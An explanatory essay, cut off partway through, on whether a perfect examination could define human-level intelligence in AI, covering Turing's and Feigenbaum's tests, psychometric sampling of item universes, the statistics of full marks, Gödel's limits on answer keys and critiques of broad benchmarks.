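# Can a perfect examination define human-level intelligence in AI systems?

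## An examination as a definition of human-level intelligence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has human-level intelligence when it can match people across the range of their intellectual abilities. Researchers have never agreed on how to tell when a system has reached that point. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that people mean different things by the phrase and that no test is universally accepted, so claims are hard to verify.

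A recurring way to define human-level intelligence is the learner task, in which a machine studies a subject and then takes an examination on it. The machine counts as human-level if it does as well as a person would. Ideally, the examination is a perfect examination, a hypothetical test that covers its whole subject and marks every answer correctly. No single author seems to have set out the task in full. It is reconstructed from proposals that computer scientists made between 1950 and 2013, the closest of which dates from 2003.

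### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with an agreed scoring method that lets researchers compare AI systems. Benchmarks are the most common examinations for AI systems, but writers at the University of Sydney (2026) object that they measure performance on tasks and not intelligence.

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure for deciding whether it applies. A cook who counts an egg as hard-boiled after ten minutes in boiling water, without looking inside, is using one. The procedure works because the cook only boils hens' eggs, and it would give the wrong result for an ostrich egg. Much of the argument about examining machines is about whether they differ from people in a way that would also make an examination give the wrong result.

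General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many domains, including ones that nobody foresaw. A domain is a bounded field of knowledge or skill, such as organic chemistry or contract law. In *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". Muehlhauser also connects general intelligence with transfer, in which a system uses what it learned in one task or domain in another. The usual contrast is with a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem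 without substantial reprogramming.

Researchers disagree about whether even people have general intelligence. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this pattern to a single underlying "g factor". The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan disputes this explanation in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, arguing that such tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, tells the same magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.

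A definition of human-level intelligence also needs a reference group, the people whose performance sets the standard, and proposals differ considerably over who they should be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. The forum post *Taboo human level intelligence* discusses a forecasting question in which a machine and three people sit the same two-hour examination, with questions that the interviewers design to favour the people. A disinterested third party marks the papers blind, and the machine succeeds if it outscores at least two of the three people. The post's writer, a physics graduate, is not at all confident of passing. The same machine could be human-level against one of these groups and fall short against another.

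### Turing's test and three readings of a pass

The idea of settling the question by examination goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because, he wrote, defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would turn the matter into something like a Gallup poll. In the game, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If the judge cannot reliably do so, the machine has done well.

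The game is in effect an oral examination without a syllabus. Turing thought the question-and-answer method suitable for almost any field of human endeavour. In the sample questions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition and the solution to a chess ending. Turing's imaginary examinee declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate after 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764, answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721. An arithmetic examiner would deduct a mark for this error, but Turing's judge might well take it as a sign that the examinee is human.

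Philosophers have argued about what passing Turing's imitation game would show ever since he proposed it. The same dispute applies to any examination, because "a system that passes is human-level" can mean at least three things.

The definition claim is the most ambitious. It holds that human-level intelligence means passing the examination, so a system has it exactly when it passes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, quote a blunt version from Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, who count an agent as intelligent "if and only if" it does outstandingly well on every established and validated test of human intelligence. Many commentators have read Turing as making the same kind of claim. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* cites several of them, including Robert French's gloss that "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent", and rejects the reading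 as fundamentally flawed because Turing never presented his game as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* agrees that Turing was not offering a definition, since he allowed that an intelligent machine might do badly in the game and so treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

People can fail an examination and still have human-level intelligence. A shrewd farmer who cannot read, for example, would fail a written examination in contract law, even if given textbooks beforehand. Someone who defines human-level intelligence by the examination could allow the questions to be read aloud, then make other changes to deal with other counterexamples. After enough changes, though, they are clearly relying on an idea of intelligence that did not come from the examination.

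The more modest evidence claim is that passing is enough to show human-level intelligence, while failing leaves the matter open. In the strict sense of "enough", as opposed to the everyday one, it must be logically impossible to pass without being intelligent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* records that people sometimes use Turing's name for purely behavioural conditions that are supposedly sufficient in this strict sense. Ned Block and John Searle deny that any such condition exists. As Legg and Hutter summarise them, a machine could in principle produce all the right answers from a gigantic table and have no real intelligence. The strict claim fails if such a table is even conceivable, although nobody could build one.

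An examination can be everyday evidence of intelligence even if it fails as a definition. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* tries to reconcile two attitudes that he considers equally well founded. One is that the Turing test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence. The other is that if a machine really did pass a full-fledged Turing test, only orneriness would stop us from calling it intelligent. These attitudes conflict only if evidence has to work like a definition. A doctor who diagnoses measles from the rash does not believe that the rash is the measles, or that nothing else could cause one. An imaginary machine that passes without being intelligent is therefore enough to refute the definition, but a critic needs a machine that somebody could actually build to cast doubt on the everyday evidence.

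Another claim is that examination scores measure progress even before any system passes. Legg and Hutter complained in 2007 that Turing's game gave researchers almost no guidance, because their systems were so far from passing. An examination gives a percentage, which can rise gradually, but a rising score may not mean progress towards human-level intelligence. Chess once seemed a good measure of such progress. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, and in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess programs did overtake the best players, but some 15 years later Muehlhauser, who recounts this history in MIRI's post, wrote that general intelligence still seemed several decades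 away. Newell and his colleagues had recognised that there might be a trick to chess that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, extremely effective but no help in understanding how people do it.

### From answering questions to studying for them

Turing's judge does not consider how the machine came by its answers. Near the end of his paper, Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it, but he meant this as a way to prepare a machine for the game, not as part of the test.

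In a 1988 speech on the grand challenges of AI, Raj Reddy, an AI pioneer and later a Turing Award winner, made study part of the test by calling for a system that could read a textbook and answer questions. Feigenbaum's *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* puts the challenge in simpler terms, as reading one chapter and then answering the questions at the back of it. AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of a 2021 report from Stanford's long-running study of AI, lists this challenge among those that researchers have fully or significantly solved, along with the world-champion chess machine. Other items on Reddy's list were still open. The report's panel, at least, treated reading a text and answering questions on it as one goal among several rather than the whole of intelligence.

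In 2012, Goertzel said he would accept that artificial general intelligence had arrived when a robot could enrol at an ordinary university, attend its courses "in the same way as humans" and graduate. A degree combines many examinations across several domains with years of lectures and coursework. The university, rather than the robot's builders, chooses the material, timetable and pass mark.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test for human-level AI in a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote. He held that real human-level AI would necessarily make it possible to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted engineers to build "educable" systems rather than a special-purpose machine for each job. These systems would have extensive but minimal built-in abilities and could learn and be taught any of thousands of occupations. Machines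 could pass the test by being able to do the jobs, even if employers still gave those jobs to people.

The employment test is hard to administer, so Muehlhauser suggested turning it back into examinations. He proposed drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and testing machines on all of them. His example was the written and driving tests for an American commercial driving licence. He admitted that this was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. In its defence, he argued that many unusually able people could probably pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should get through the training much faster. Under this defence, the machine is compared with a hypothetical person who has a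 separate lifetime to learn each job, rather than with any real person.

### Feigenbaum's reading machine

Edward Feigenbaum approached the problem after decades of building expert systems, programs that rival human specialists within one narrow domain, such as a branch of medicine or engineering. The main lesson he drew from them was that knowledge matters more than clever reasoning. He could see both the mathematics department and the medical school from his window at Stanford, and he observed that in a medical emergency he would ask his colleagues to rush him to the doctors, even though some of the world's most powerful reasoners were in the mathematics department. But people had to encode an expert system's knowledge by hand, piece by piece, so in 2003 he posed the challenge of having the machine acquire it by reading.

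People first choose a domain, such as molecular biology, and encode by hand a novice's understanding of it, which they can take straight from a good elementary textbook. Programmers then write software that reads the next text in the field and adds what it finds to this initial knowledge. Feigenbaum treated the ordering of more advanced readings as a problem in educational engineering, with the advantage that the engineers can inspect what the system knows at any time.

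He allowed some human help. A person may answer the program's queries when it cannot understand the wording of a text, add a concept that it missed, or correct a misunderstanding. But people's changes may account for no more than ten percent of all the symbolic structures in the knowledge base. This limit follows from the purpose of the exercise, because building a large knowledge base becomes roughly ten times faster if people supply at most a tenth of the structures.

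Feigenbaum proposed comparing computers with people at successive stages of education, starting with students who have just completed a college major, then those finishing a master's degree or a doctorate, "and so on up the normal levels of human performance". He called the highest level the Feigenbaum Test. In it, a member of the US National Academies acts as judge and questions both the computer and another member from the same field, without knowing which is which. The judge may pose problems or ask for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The organisers repeat this in three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and the computer passes if the judge in any one of them cannot reliably tell it from the scientist. In a further stage, the computer must keep up with new literature, with less help than before, and pass at least one of two tests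 held over four years.

Nearly every part of the learner task is here, including the study material, the limit on help and the human scale of achievement. Feigenbaum called success along any single dimension "partial intelligence" and expected his field to be content with it for a long time. He did not claim that a system which passed would be intelligent in the full sense, so his checkpoints are a fairly pure case of the progress claim. His top stage also shares a problem with Turing's test. As he noticed himself, an "ultraintelligent" computer would fail because it would keep offering theories that no human had reached, which would make it easy to tell from the human scientist. An ordinary examination, with a pass mark and no upper limit, does not have this problem.

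### The learner task stated exactly

Take a domain $D$. A learner $A$ receives study material $M$ about $D$ and a budget $b$, which caps whatever the study may consume: hours, computation, questions to a teacher. When the budget runs out the learner sits an examination $E$ made up of $n$ items, $q_1$ to $q_n$, and gives the answers $a_1$ to $a_n$. A marking rule $m$ returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something in between if the examiners allow partial credit. The score is the average:

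$$s_E(A, M, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(q_i, a_i)$$

The criterion is that $A$ counts as human-level in $D$ if

$$s_E(A, M, b) \ge h$$

where $h$ is a threshold that the examiners take from the reference group. Turning "if" into "if and only if" yields the definition claim. In Feigenbaum's version the novice encoding and the later texts make up $M$, the ten percent rule is part of $b$, and the threshold rises from the standard of a graduating student to that of a doctor of philosophy. The older proposals fill the same slots, though some leave one empty.

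| Proposal | Study material | Examination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | None specified | A judge's typed questions on any topic | The judge cannot reliably pick out the machine |
| Reddy | A chapter of a textbook | The questions at its end | None specified |
| Feigenbaum | Hand-coded novice knowledge, then further texts | Checkpoints from college major to doctorate, then the Feigenbaum Test | Human-level performance at each stage |
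| Goertzel | A university's classes | The university's own assessments | A degree |
| Nilsson, with Muehlhauser's exams | Training for each job | One vocational exam per job | The standard of each exam |

The words "in $D$" limit what a pass can show. If the criterion covers one domain, machines met it long ago. Feigenbaum recalls that Herbert Gelernter's early program for proving theorems in plane geometry did better on a standardised test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it. The program's knowledge of geometry was built in, so it did not have to study the subject. The result put a machine above high-school level in plane geometry but did not support any wider claim.

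A more demanding version requires a pass in every domain on a list $L$, as Muehlhauser's vocational exams do. It then matters whether one learner must pass them all or each domain may have its own program. Muehlhauser imagines a "Kludge AI" that joins the best narrow programs of the day into one system, which is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. If its builders know the list in advance, they can add a component for each domain until the system passes, but it may still be unable to learn anything off the list.

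Letting the examiner choose the domain $D$ only after the builders have finished $A$ closes that route. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs the task and keeps it from both the machine and the human subject until the test begins. Ng complains that the test sets of ordinary benchmarks exist in advance, so AI teams end up tuning their models to them at least indirectly. Adams and colleagues apply the same demand to the machine's design: a new task must not require people to reprogram it. IBM's Watson, which beat two all-time champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would have failed this requirement, because moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming as well as new reading. Adams and colleagues compare such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person before each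 new kind of task. An examiner can still try only a handful of domains, and a pass in those is evidence about the rest but not proof.

People also tend to confuse a perfect examination with a perfect examinee. A perfect examination covers the domain and has a marking rule that never errs, but a candidate need not score 100% on it. A good chemist would lose marks, quite possibly many, on a perfect examination in organic chemistry, because no chemist knows the whole subject. If $h$ were 100%, no human being would be human-level. Feigenbaum wrote that a computational intelligence need not be perfect, since to err is "the fate of all intelligence". Full marks on a flawed examination also prove less than they seem to, because where the answer key is wrong, a candidate can earn the mark only by repeating the mistake.

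### The case for the criterion

The learner task judges only behaviour. Feigenbaum gives the reasoning in his account of Turing: computers are not like brains, but if a person and a computer perform the same acts and we call the person intelligent for them, we should call the computer intelligent too. Universities already judge students this way. Examiners award degrees without inspecting what goes on in candidates' heads, so they don't need an agreed theory of consciousness. Block and Searle would say that passing such a test leaves the important thing unproved. Legg and Hutter point out that this objection applies equally to any test that considers only outward behaviour, including most intelligence tests for people.

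Legg and Hutter have a practical worry about giving machines tests designed for humans. These tests rest on assumptions about the person taking them, above all that the person is not merely a collection of special programs for answering that sort of question. This is a safe assumption for people, and even for apes, but a computer could be exactly such a collection. It could earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else.

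The study period partly addresses this worry, and it is probably the best thing about the learner task. An examination by itself measures what a system can do on the day, whether the system learned it or a programmer built it in. If the material is new to the learner, a poor score before study and a good one after it show that the learner acquired something. That condition is hard to meet for a system that has already been trained on most of the world's textbooks. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* rests on a related conjecture, that human intelligence is distinguished by the ability to learn from other people's experience through language, so that a verbal description can change someone's behaviour much as living through the events would. Studying a textbook is a formal case of this kind of learning.

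Humans also already sit examinations in great numbers, so past papers, experienced markers and records of how people at each stage perform provide a basis for $h$. Intelligence testing began with comparisons of this kind. As Adams and colleagues note, the scale that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised for French schoolchildren in 1905 came with norms for each age, so a tester could compare any child with others.

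An examination also requires much less pretence than Turing's game. To pass for human in the game, a machine has to feign slow arithmetic and typing errors. Judges can also mistake humans for machines. Legg and Hutter report that at least one person has failed a Turing test, with a judge explaining that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". An examination on Shakespeare would presumably have rewarded that knowledge.

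The last argument is about honesty in making claims. Someone who says that a system is "about as smart as a person" has said very little that anybody could check. To state this as a result on the learner task, they must name the domain, the study material, the budget, the examination and the people whose scores set the threshold. A sceptic can then object to any of these or rerun the test. The prediction about chess was similarly specific enough for events to show that it was wrong.

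## Whether a test can cover a whole domain

A perfect examination in organic chemistry would contain every question that belongs to the subject, so nobody could write it or finish it. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, therefore treats an actual examination as a sample from an item universe, the set of all questions that belong to the domain. Examiners want to know a candidate's universe score, the share of the item universe that the candidate would answer correctly. An ordinary examination only estimates this score, whereas a perfect one would give it directly.

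### The examination as a sample

The term "universe score" comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his collaborators developed in the 1960s. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) describes the theory's subject as how adequately one can infer a universe score from a set of observations. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues wrote in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, that whoever makes a decision from a score "is almost never interested in the response given to the particular stimulus objects" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, *Generalizability Theory*, 1981). An admissions tutor, for example, would ideally use an applicant's average over every question that would have served equally well, rather than whether the applicant can balance the equation in question 7.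 The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) still treats an observed score as one of many that the same person might have obtained on parallel versions of a test.

In the notation of the learner task, let $Q$ be the item universe and give each item $q$ a weight $w(q)$, with the weights adding up to 1. With the marking rule $m$ as before, and $a_q$ for the learner's answer to item $q$, the universe score is

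$$U(A) = \sum_{q \in Q} w(q)\, m(q, a_q)$$

With equal weights and no partial credit, this is the share of items that the learner gets right. If examiners draw $n$ items at random according to the weights, the learner's score will equal $U$ on average, with a typical error of $\sqrt{U(1-U)/n}$. For a learner with a universe score of 80%, the typical error is 4 percentage points on a 100-item paper and 0.8 points on a 2,500-item paper. The size of the universe hardly affects this error, so a 2,500-item paper is about as accurate for a universe of a billion items as for a universe of a million.

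Examiners usually sample other things besides items, such as raters. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) works through an imaginary writing test in which raters score essays written to set prompts. Some people do better on one prompt and some on another, and in Brennan's figures this contributes almost four times as much variance as raters' differing opinions of particular people. With three prompts and two raters, the standard error of a person's score is 0.35, which is large when the universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Extra prompts would reduce the error faster than extra raters. The error falls to 0.30 if the investigator only wants to compare people who wrote on the same prompts, because an unusually hard set of prompts affects all of them. When examiners set the threshold $h$ in the learner task, they therefore get a fairer comparison by having the reference group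 sit the same paper as the machine than by reusing a pass mark from last year's paper.

### Tests that a rule can generate

All of this assumes that there is a universe of items to draw from. Hively, Patterson and Page (1968), in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*, worked with arithmetic, which is about the most favourable subject. Wells Hively's method relies on the item form, which *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item Task Model Data* (2017) describes as a list of rules for generating or selecting a set of related items. "Add two whole numbers, each between 1 and 999" is a simple item form. It generates 998,001 items, and a rule also computes the sums for the answer key. Also in 1968, H. G. Osburn pointed out, in a paper that the testing company Caveon quotes, that a score on items drawn at random from an explicitly defined universe is an unbiased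 estimate of the score on the whole universe. "Unbiased" here means right on average over many random tests, so a candidate's score on any single test may still be too high or too low.

When the candidate is a machine, examiners can test every sum instead of a sample. A short program can work through all 998,001 sums in under a second, so a perfect examination in adding numbers below a thousand, which a pocket calculator would pass, already exists for all practical purposes.

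Other tasks fall between addition and subjects with no item form. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, lists how testers obtain instances of some familiar ones. For addition they draw numbers from a range, for sudoku they use a random puzzle generator, and for translation they take texts from a large finite corpus. A translator could face an unlimited number of texts, so a random sample from the corpus represents the corpus but not necessarily translation as a whole. Hernández-Orallo also prefers large, randomly drawn sets of items because a candidate can answer a small fixed set from a memorised table.

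Even when a rule defines the item universe, the examiner must still decide how likely each item is to appear on the test. Suppose an addition test draws numbers from 0 to 999,999, all equally likely. Nine out of ten numbers will have six digits, and a sum of two single-digit numbers will come up about once in ten billion items. The test will almost never include the sums people do most often, although they are all in its item universe. A shopkeeper and a number theorist could agree on which items belong in the universe but want them weighted differently.

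### What full marks on a random sample show

Suppose a learner gets full marks on a random sample. Let $e$ be the share of the item universe that it would get wrong, so that $e = 1 - U$ when there is no partial credit. Each item drawn has a probability of $1-e$ of being one that the learner can answer. If the examiners draw the items independently, the probability of full marks on all $n$ of them is

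$$P(\text{full marks}) = (1-e)^n$$

A learner that would fail 1% of all possible questions in a domain has a 37% chance of full marks on a test of 100 random questions. On 2,500 questions, the number in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions for AI systems, the chance is practically zero. But a learner that would fail 0.1% of the domain's questions still has about an 8% chance of full marks on 2,500 random ones.

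The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a learner who gets full marks. Setting $(1-e)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $e$ gives $e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound. If the learner's true failure rate were higher, the chance of full marks would have been less than 5%.

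| Items on the paper | Chance of full marks if $e$ = 1% | Chance of full marks if $e$ = 0.1% | 95% upper bound on $e$ after full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | practically 0 | 8% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

Testing a random sample of items can put an upper bound on a learner's failure rate, but that bound never reaches zero. To show that the learner makes no mistakes at all, the examiners would have to set every item, as they can for small sums. For most purposes, though, a sample is enough. If a learner answered 300 random items without a mistake, the bound would be about 1%, and in most subjects no human specialist could do that well.

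Full marks are weaker evidence when questions come in groups. If a 100-question exam consists of 20 reading passages with five questions each, and a learner that misunderstands a passage gets all five wrong, the exam has closer to 20 independent questions than 100. Full marks would then rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

Rare items are a worse problem. In an imaginary medical domain, one case in 2,000 is a dangerous condition that looks like a harmless one. A learner that always gets this condition wrong and every other case right has a failure rate of 0.05%. It has a 95% chance of full marks on a test of 100 random cases and a 29% chance on a test of 2,500. If it got full marks on the longer test, the examiners could correctly report that it probably fails no more than 0.12% of cases. If a hospital then gave it 10,000 patients a year, it would miss every case of the dangerous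 condition, about five a year.

The universe score counts each error according to the item's weight. Weights based on how often cases occur don't reflect how much harm an error does. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff made a similar complaint about comparing accuracies across benchmarks. She wrote that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more.

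Examiners can test for rare dangers by setting extra items on them, but only for dangers that someone has thought to list. To show that the learner misses fewer than 1% of the dangerous cases, they would need about 300 of those cases, all answered correctly, in addition to the ordinary ones.

### All of arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem

Addition below a thousand is a tiny part of arithmetic. Besides raising the question of the answer key, extending the domain to all whole numbers makes it impossible to give every item an equal chance of being chosen. The probabilities must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero. "The share of all sums that the learner gets right" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses unequal weights. With any such weights, some finite set of items carries at least 99% of the total, so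 the universe score mostly reflects performance on that set.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, sets a deeper limit on the answer key. A formal system consists of axioms that a machine could list and rules of proof that a machine could check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the form that J. Barkley Rosser later gave it, the theorem shows that for any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication, there is some statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor refute.

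An examination in arithmetic could ask candidates to mark statements about whole numbers true or false. One item might be "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. A mechanical answer key would be a program that gives the correct verdict on any such statement. An examiner with this program could build a formal system by taking as axioms all the statements it marks true. The system would be consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, and it would settle every statement in arithmetic. Gödel's theorem rules out such a system, so no program can perfectly mark an examination that covers the whole of arithmetic.

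This result is narrower than it may sound. Any finite examination of this kind has a correct answer key. With 100 statements there are $2^{100}$ possible lists of "true" and "false", and one of them is right, although finding it might take mathematicians centuries. In some restricted domains, a mechanical procedure can decide every statement. Mojżesz Presburger gave one in 1929 for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later found one for elementary geometry. Examiners can also ask for formal proofs, which a machine can check line by line, instead of true-or-false answers, and they can set only theorems that someone has already proved.

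The theorem also does not give people an advantage over machines. It limits the answer key no matter who takes the examination, and human mathematicians have no complete key to arithmetic either. It has little practical effect on examiners, because those who want a usable test in arithmetic will restrict the domain anyway. Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* remarks that a benchmark nobody can compute would have no practical value, however good it was otherwise.

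### Medicine, law and other open domains

In medicine and law, the difficulty arises well before Gödel's theorem becomes relevant, because these fields have no item form, meaning a rule that generates all and only the questions that belong to the domain. Two professors of contract law would draw up different lists of questions. Generalizability theory does not settle which list is right because, as Brennan explains, the investigator decides what belongs to the universe. One investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another might want high-school teachers and have little interest in the first investigator's results, and neither would be wrong.

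The choice of weights can decide whether a learner passes. Suppose a learner would correctly answer 95% of questions about common conditions and 40% of questions about rare ones. If the examiners weight questions by how often patients come in with each kind of condition, and rare conditions account for 5% of visits, the universe score is about 92%. If they weight common and rare conditions equally, as a textbook with a chapter on each disease might suggest, the score is 67.5%. With a threshold of 70%, the same answers make the learner human-level in medicine under the first weighting but not the second. Both weightings are reasonable. A family doctor might prefer the first, and a consultant in a referral hospital might prefer the second.

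Open domains also change. A new high court judgment can make a correct answer in contract law wrong, and a new drug can do the same to an answer about treatment. A universe score in either subject needs a date, because it can become inaccurate even if the learner has forgotten nothing.

Some of what doctors and lawyers know is practical. On a written test, a candidate might perfectly describe how to examine a painful abdomen but be unable to feel the swelling. Medical schools test some of these skills at practical stations, with actors playing the patients. An examiner who wanted to test a machine on them would have to decide whether a machine without hands fails medicine or whether to leave those items out. That decision changes which skills the result for "medicine" covers.

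A test also cannot include questions that nobody has thought of yet. An examiner in 1975 could not have set a question on AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, but physicians who qualified in 1975 later had to treat patients with it. Their training was supposed to prepare them for new diseases as well as those in their textbooks. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make the general point with the example of a student who is good at mathematics. Calling the student good means that they could solve problems they have never seen, as well as those they have already solved. Examiners can test this to some extent by writing new questions, but only ones that occur to somebody at the time.

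Barack and Jaegle go further and argue that an agent's performance generally will not carry over to a new context, so intelligence is a property of the agent and its surroundings together. If they are right, the universe must include not only the questions but also where the candidate answers them, with what tools and among which colleagues. In principle, examiners using generalizability theory can sample settings just as they sample raters. But 10,000 questions in 50 settings would make a universe of 500,000 combinations. The examiners would also need a list of the settings, and nobody has one for medicine.

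### The museum of everything

AI researchers face the same difficulty when they build benchmarks for broad abilities. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark that claims to measure general ability fails in a similar way, because any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context.

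They explicitly set aside artificial general intelligence and focus on the more modest claims that a dataset measures vision or language understanding in general. If the argument succeeds against those claims, it should succeed more easily against a claim about intelligence as a whole.

One of their two main cases is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose creators presented it as an evaluation of general language understanding. They started with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and cut these to eight or nine, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. Raji and colleagues mention negation and pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, as gaps. When a Microsoft model passed the human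 score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company still called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The other case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. An analysis of its 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India. Its creators translated their search queries into several languages, but not Hindi. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that Hindi queries would have produced very different pictures for words like "wedding" and "spice".

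Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score, and construct validity concerns whether the test represents the ability that the conclusion is about. A score may accurately measure a system's performance on ImageNet and still be poor evidence about its visual ability.

The museum comparison proves less than it seems to, because a finite sample can still be informative. The formula for full marks shows how much a few thousand random items can reveal about an enormous universe. If Grover's museum had chosen its exhibits at random from a complete catalogue of the world's objects, a visitor could have learned a lot about the world by walking through it.

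How the items were chosen is a much more serious problem. GLUE does not draw its tasks at random from a list of all language tasks, since no such list exists, so the $3/n$ bound does not apply to language understanding. Adding 10,000 more items from the same sources would give a more precise estimate of how well a system does on items from those sources, but would not bring that estimate any closer to the system's general ability. This is why Raji and colleagues say that expanding the benchmark is not the solution.

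"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" is perhaps too pessimistic here. Adding Indian weddings to ImageNet would correct a known gap and make it a better test of vision, though adding images could not show that no important gap remains. The paper recommends using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and investigating broader abilities by other means, including systematically built test suites, audits and close analysis of a system's errors.

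### Stipulating the domain

Someone with experience of measurement might think this standard is unreasonable. Pollsters interview a thousand voters out of tens of millions, and nobody objects that the sample is finite. Economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that statisticians have chosen, although shops sell many things that are not in it. An examiner could likewise publish a syllabus and a set of weights, stipulate that these define the domain, and draw a representative sample from it.

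This reply succeeds for a narrow enough domain. If a licensing body publishes a bank of 5,000 questions and draws 300 of them at random, a candidate who gets full marks could probably answer at least 99% of the bank. Publishing the bank also gives a pass mark such as 90% a definite meaning, whereas 90% of "contract law" would be vague. *Setting Standards*, a discussion of how testers choose pass marks, questions how meaningful a standard would be if the testers had not carefully identified the content it covers and represented that content in the test items.

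Critics can compare a pollster's sample with the population, because voters exist before the poll and many countries list them in an electoral register. An examiner has no such list to check against. If a pollster instead defined "the voters" as people with landline telephones, a random sample would accurately describe people with landlines, but interviewing more of them would never correct for the difference between that group and all voters. An examiner in medicine is closer to this second pollster. Statistics can support the inference from 300 questions to the bank of 5,000 as securely as the budget allows, but whether the bank represents medicine is a matter of judgement, and drawing more questions from it doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

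The price index is a better comparison. Statisticians revise the basket as people's spending changes, and they know that pensioners and students face different rates of inflation. The index is still useful because it applies a stated method consistently, which lets people compare one year with the next. A stipulated examination can be useful in the same way, as a measure of progress or as everyday evidence that a system knows a subject. But it cannot support the definition claim, that having human-level ability in medicine just means passing the examination. Under that definition, a system could gain or lose human-level ability because the examiners revised their syllabus, even if the system itself had not changed.

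A three-hour university exam may have only ten questions. If those were a random sample, full marks on all ten would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Examiners trust such exams because a student who can solve one unfamiliar problem on reaction mechanisms can usually solve others like it, so one question stands in for a whole topic. This relies on the kind of assumption about human candidates that Legg and Hutter warned may fail for a machine.

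## Marking, the pass mark and the choice of human

An examination that covered its whole domain would still need correct marking, and real marking contains errors even in mathematics, where most people would expect no dispute about the right answers. Examiners must also choose a pass mark, and to call it "human-level" they must decide which humans they mean.

### Errors in the answer key

Somebody who knows the answers has to write the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for a share $k$ of the items. Let $c$ be the share of the correctly keyed items that a candidate gets right, and let $r$ be the share of the wrongly keyed items on which the candidate gives the same wrong answer as the key. The candidate's score is then

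$$s = (1-k)\,c + k\,r$$

An infallible candidate has $c = 1$ and $r = 0$, and so scores 95% if 5% of the key is wrong. To get full marks, a candidate must reproduce every error in the key ($r = 1$).

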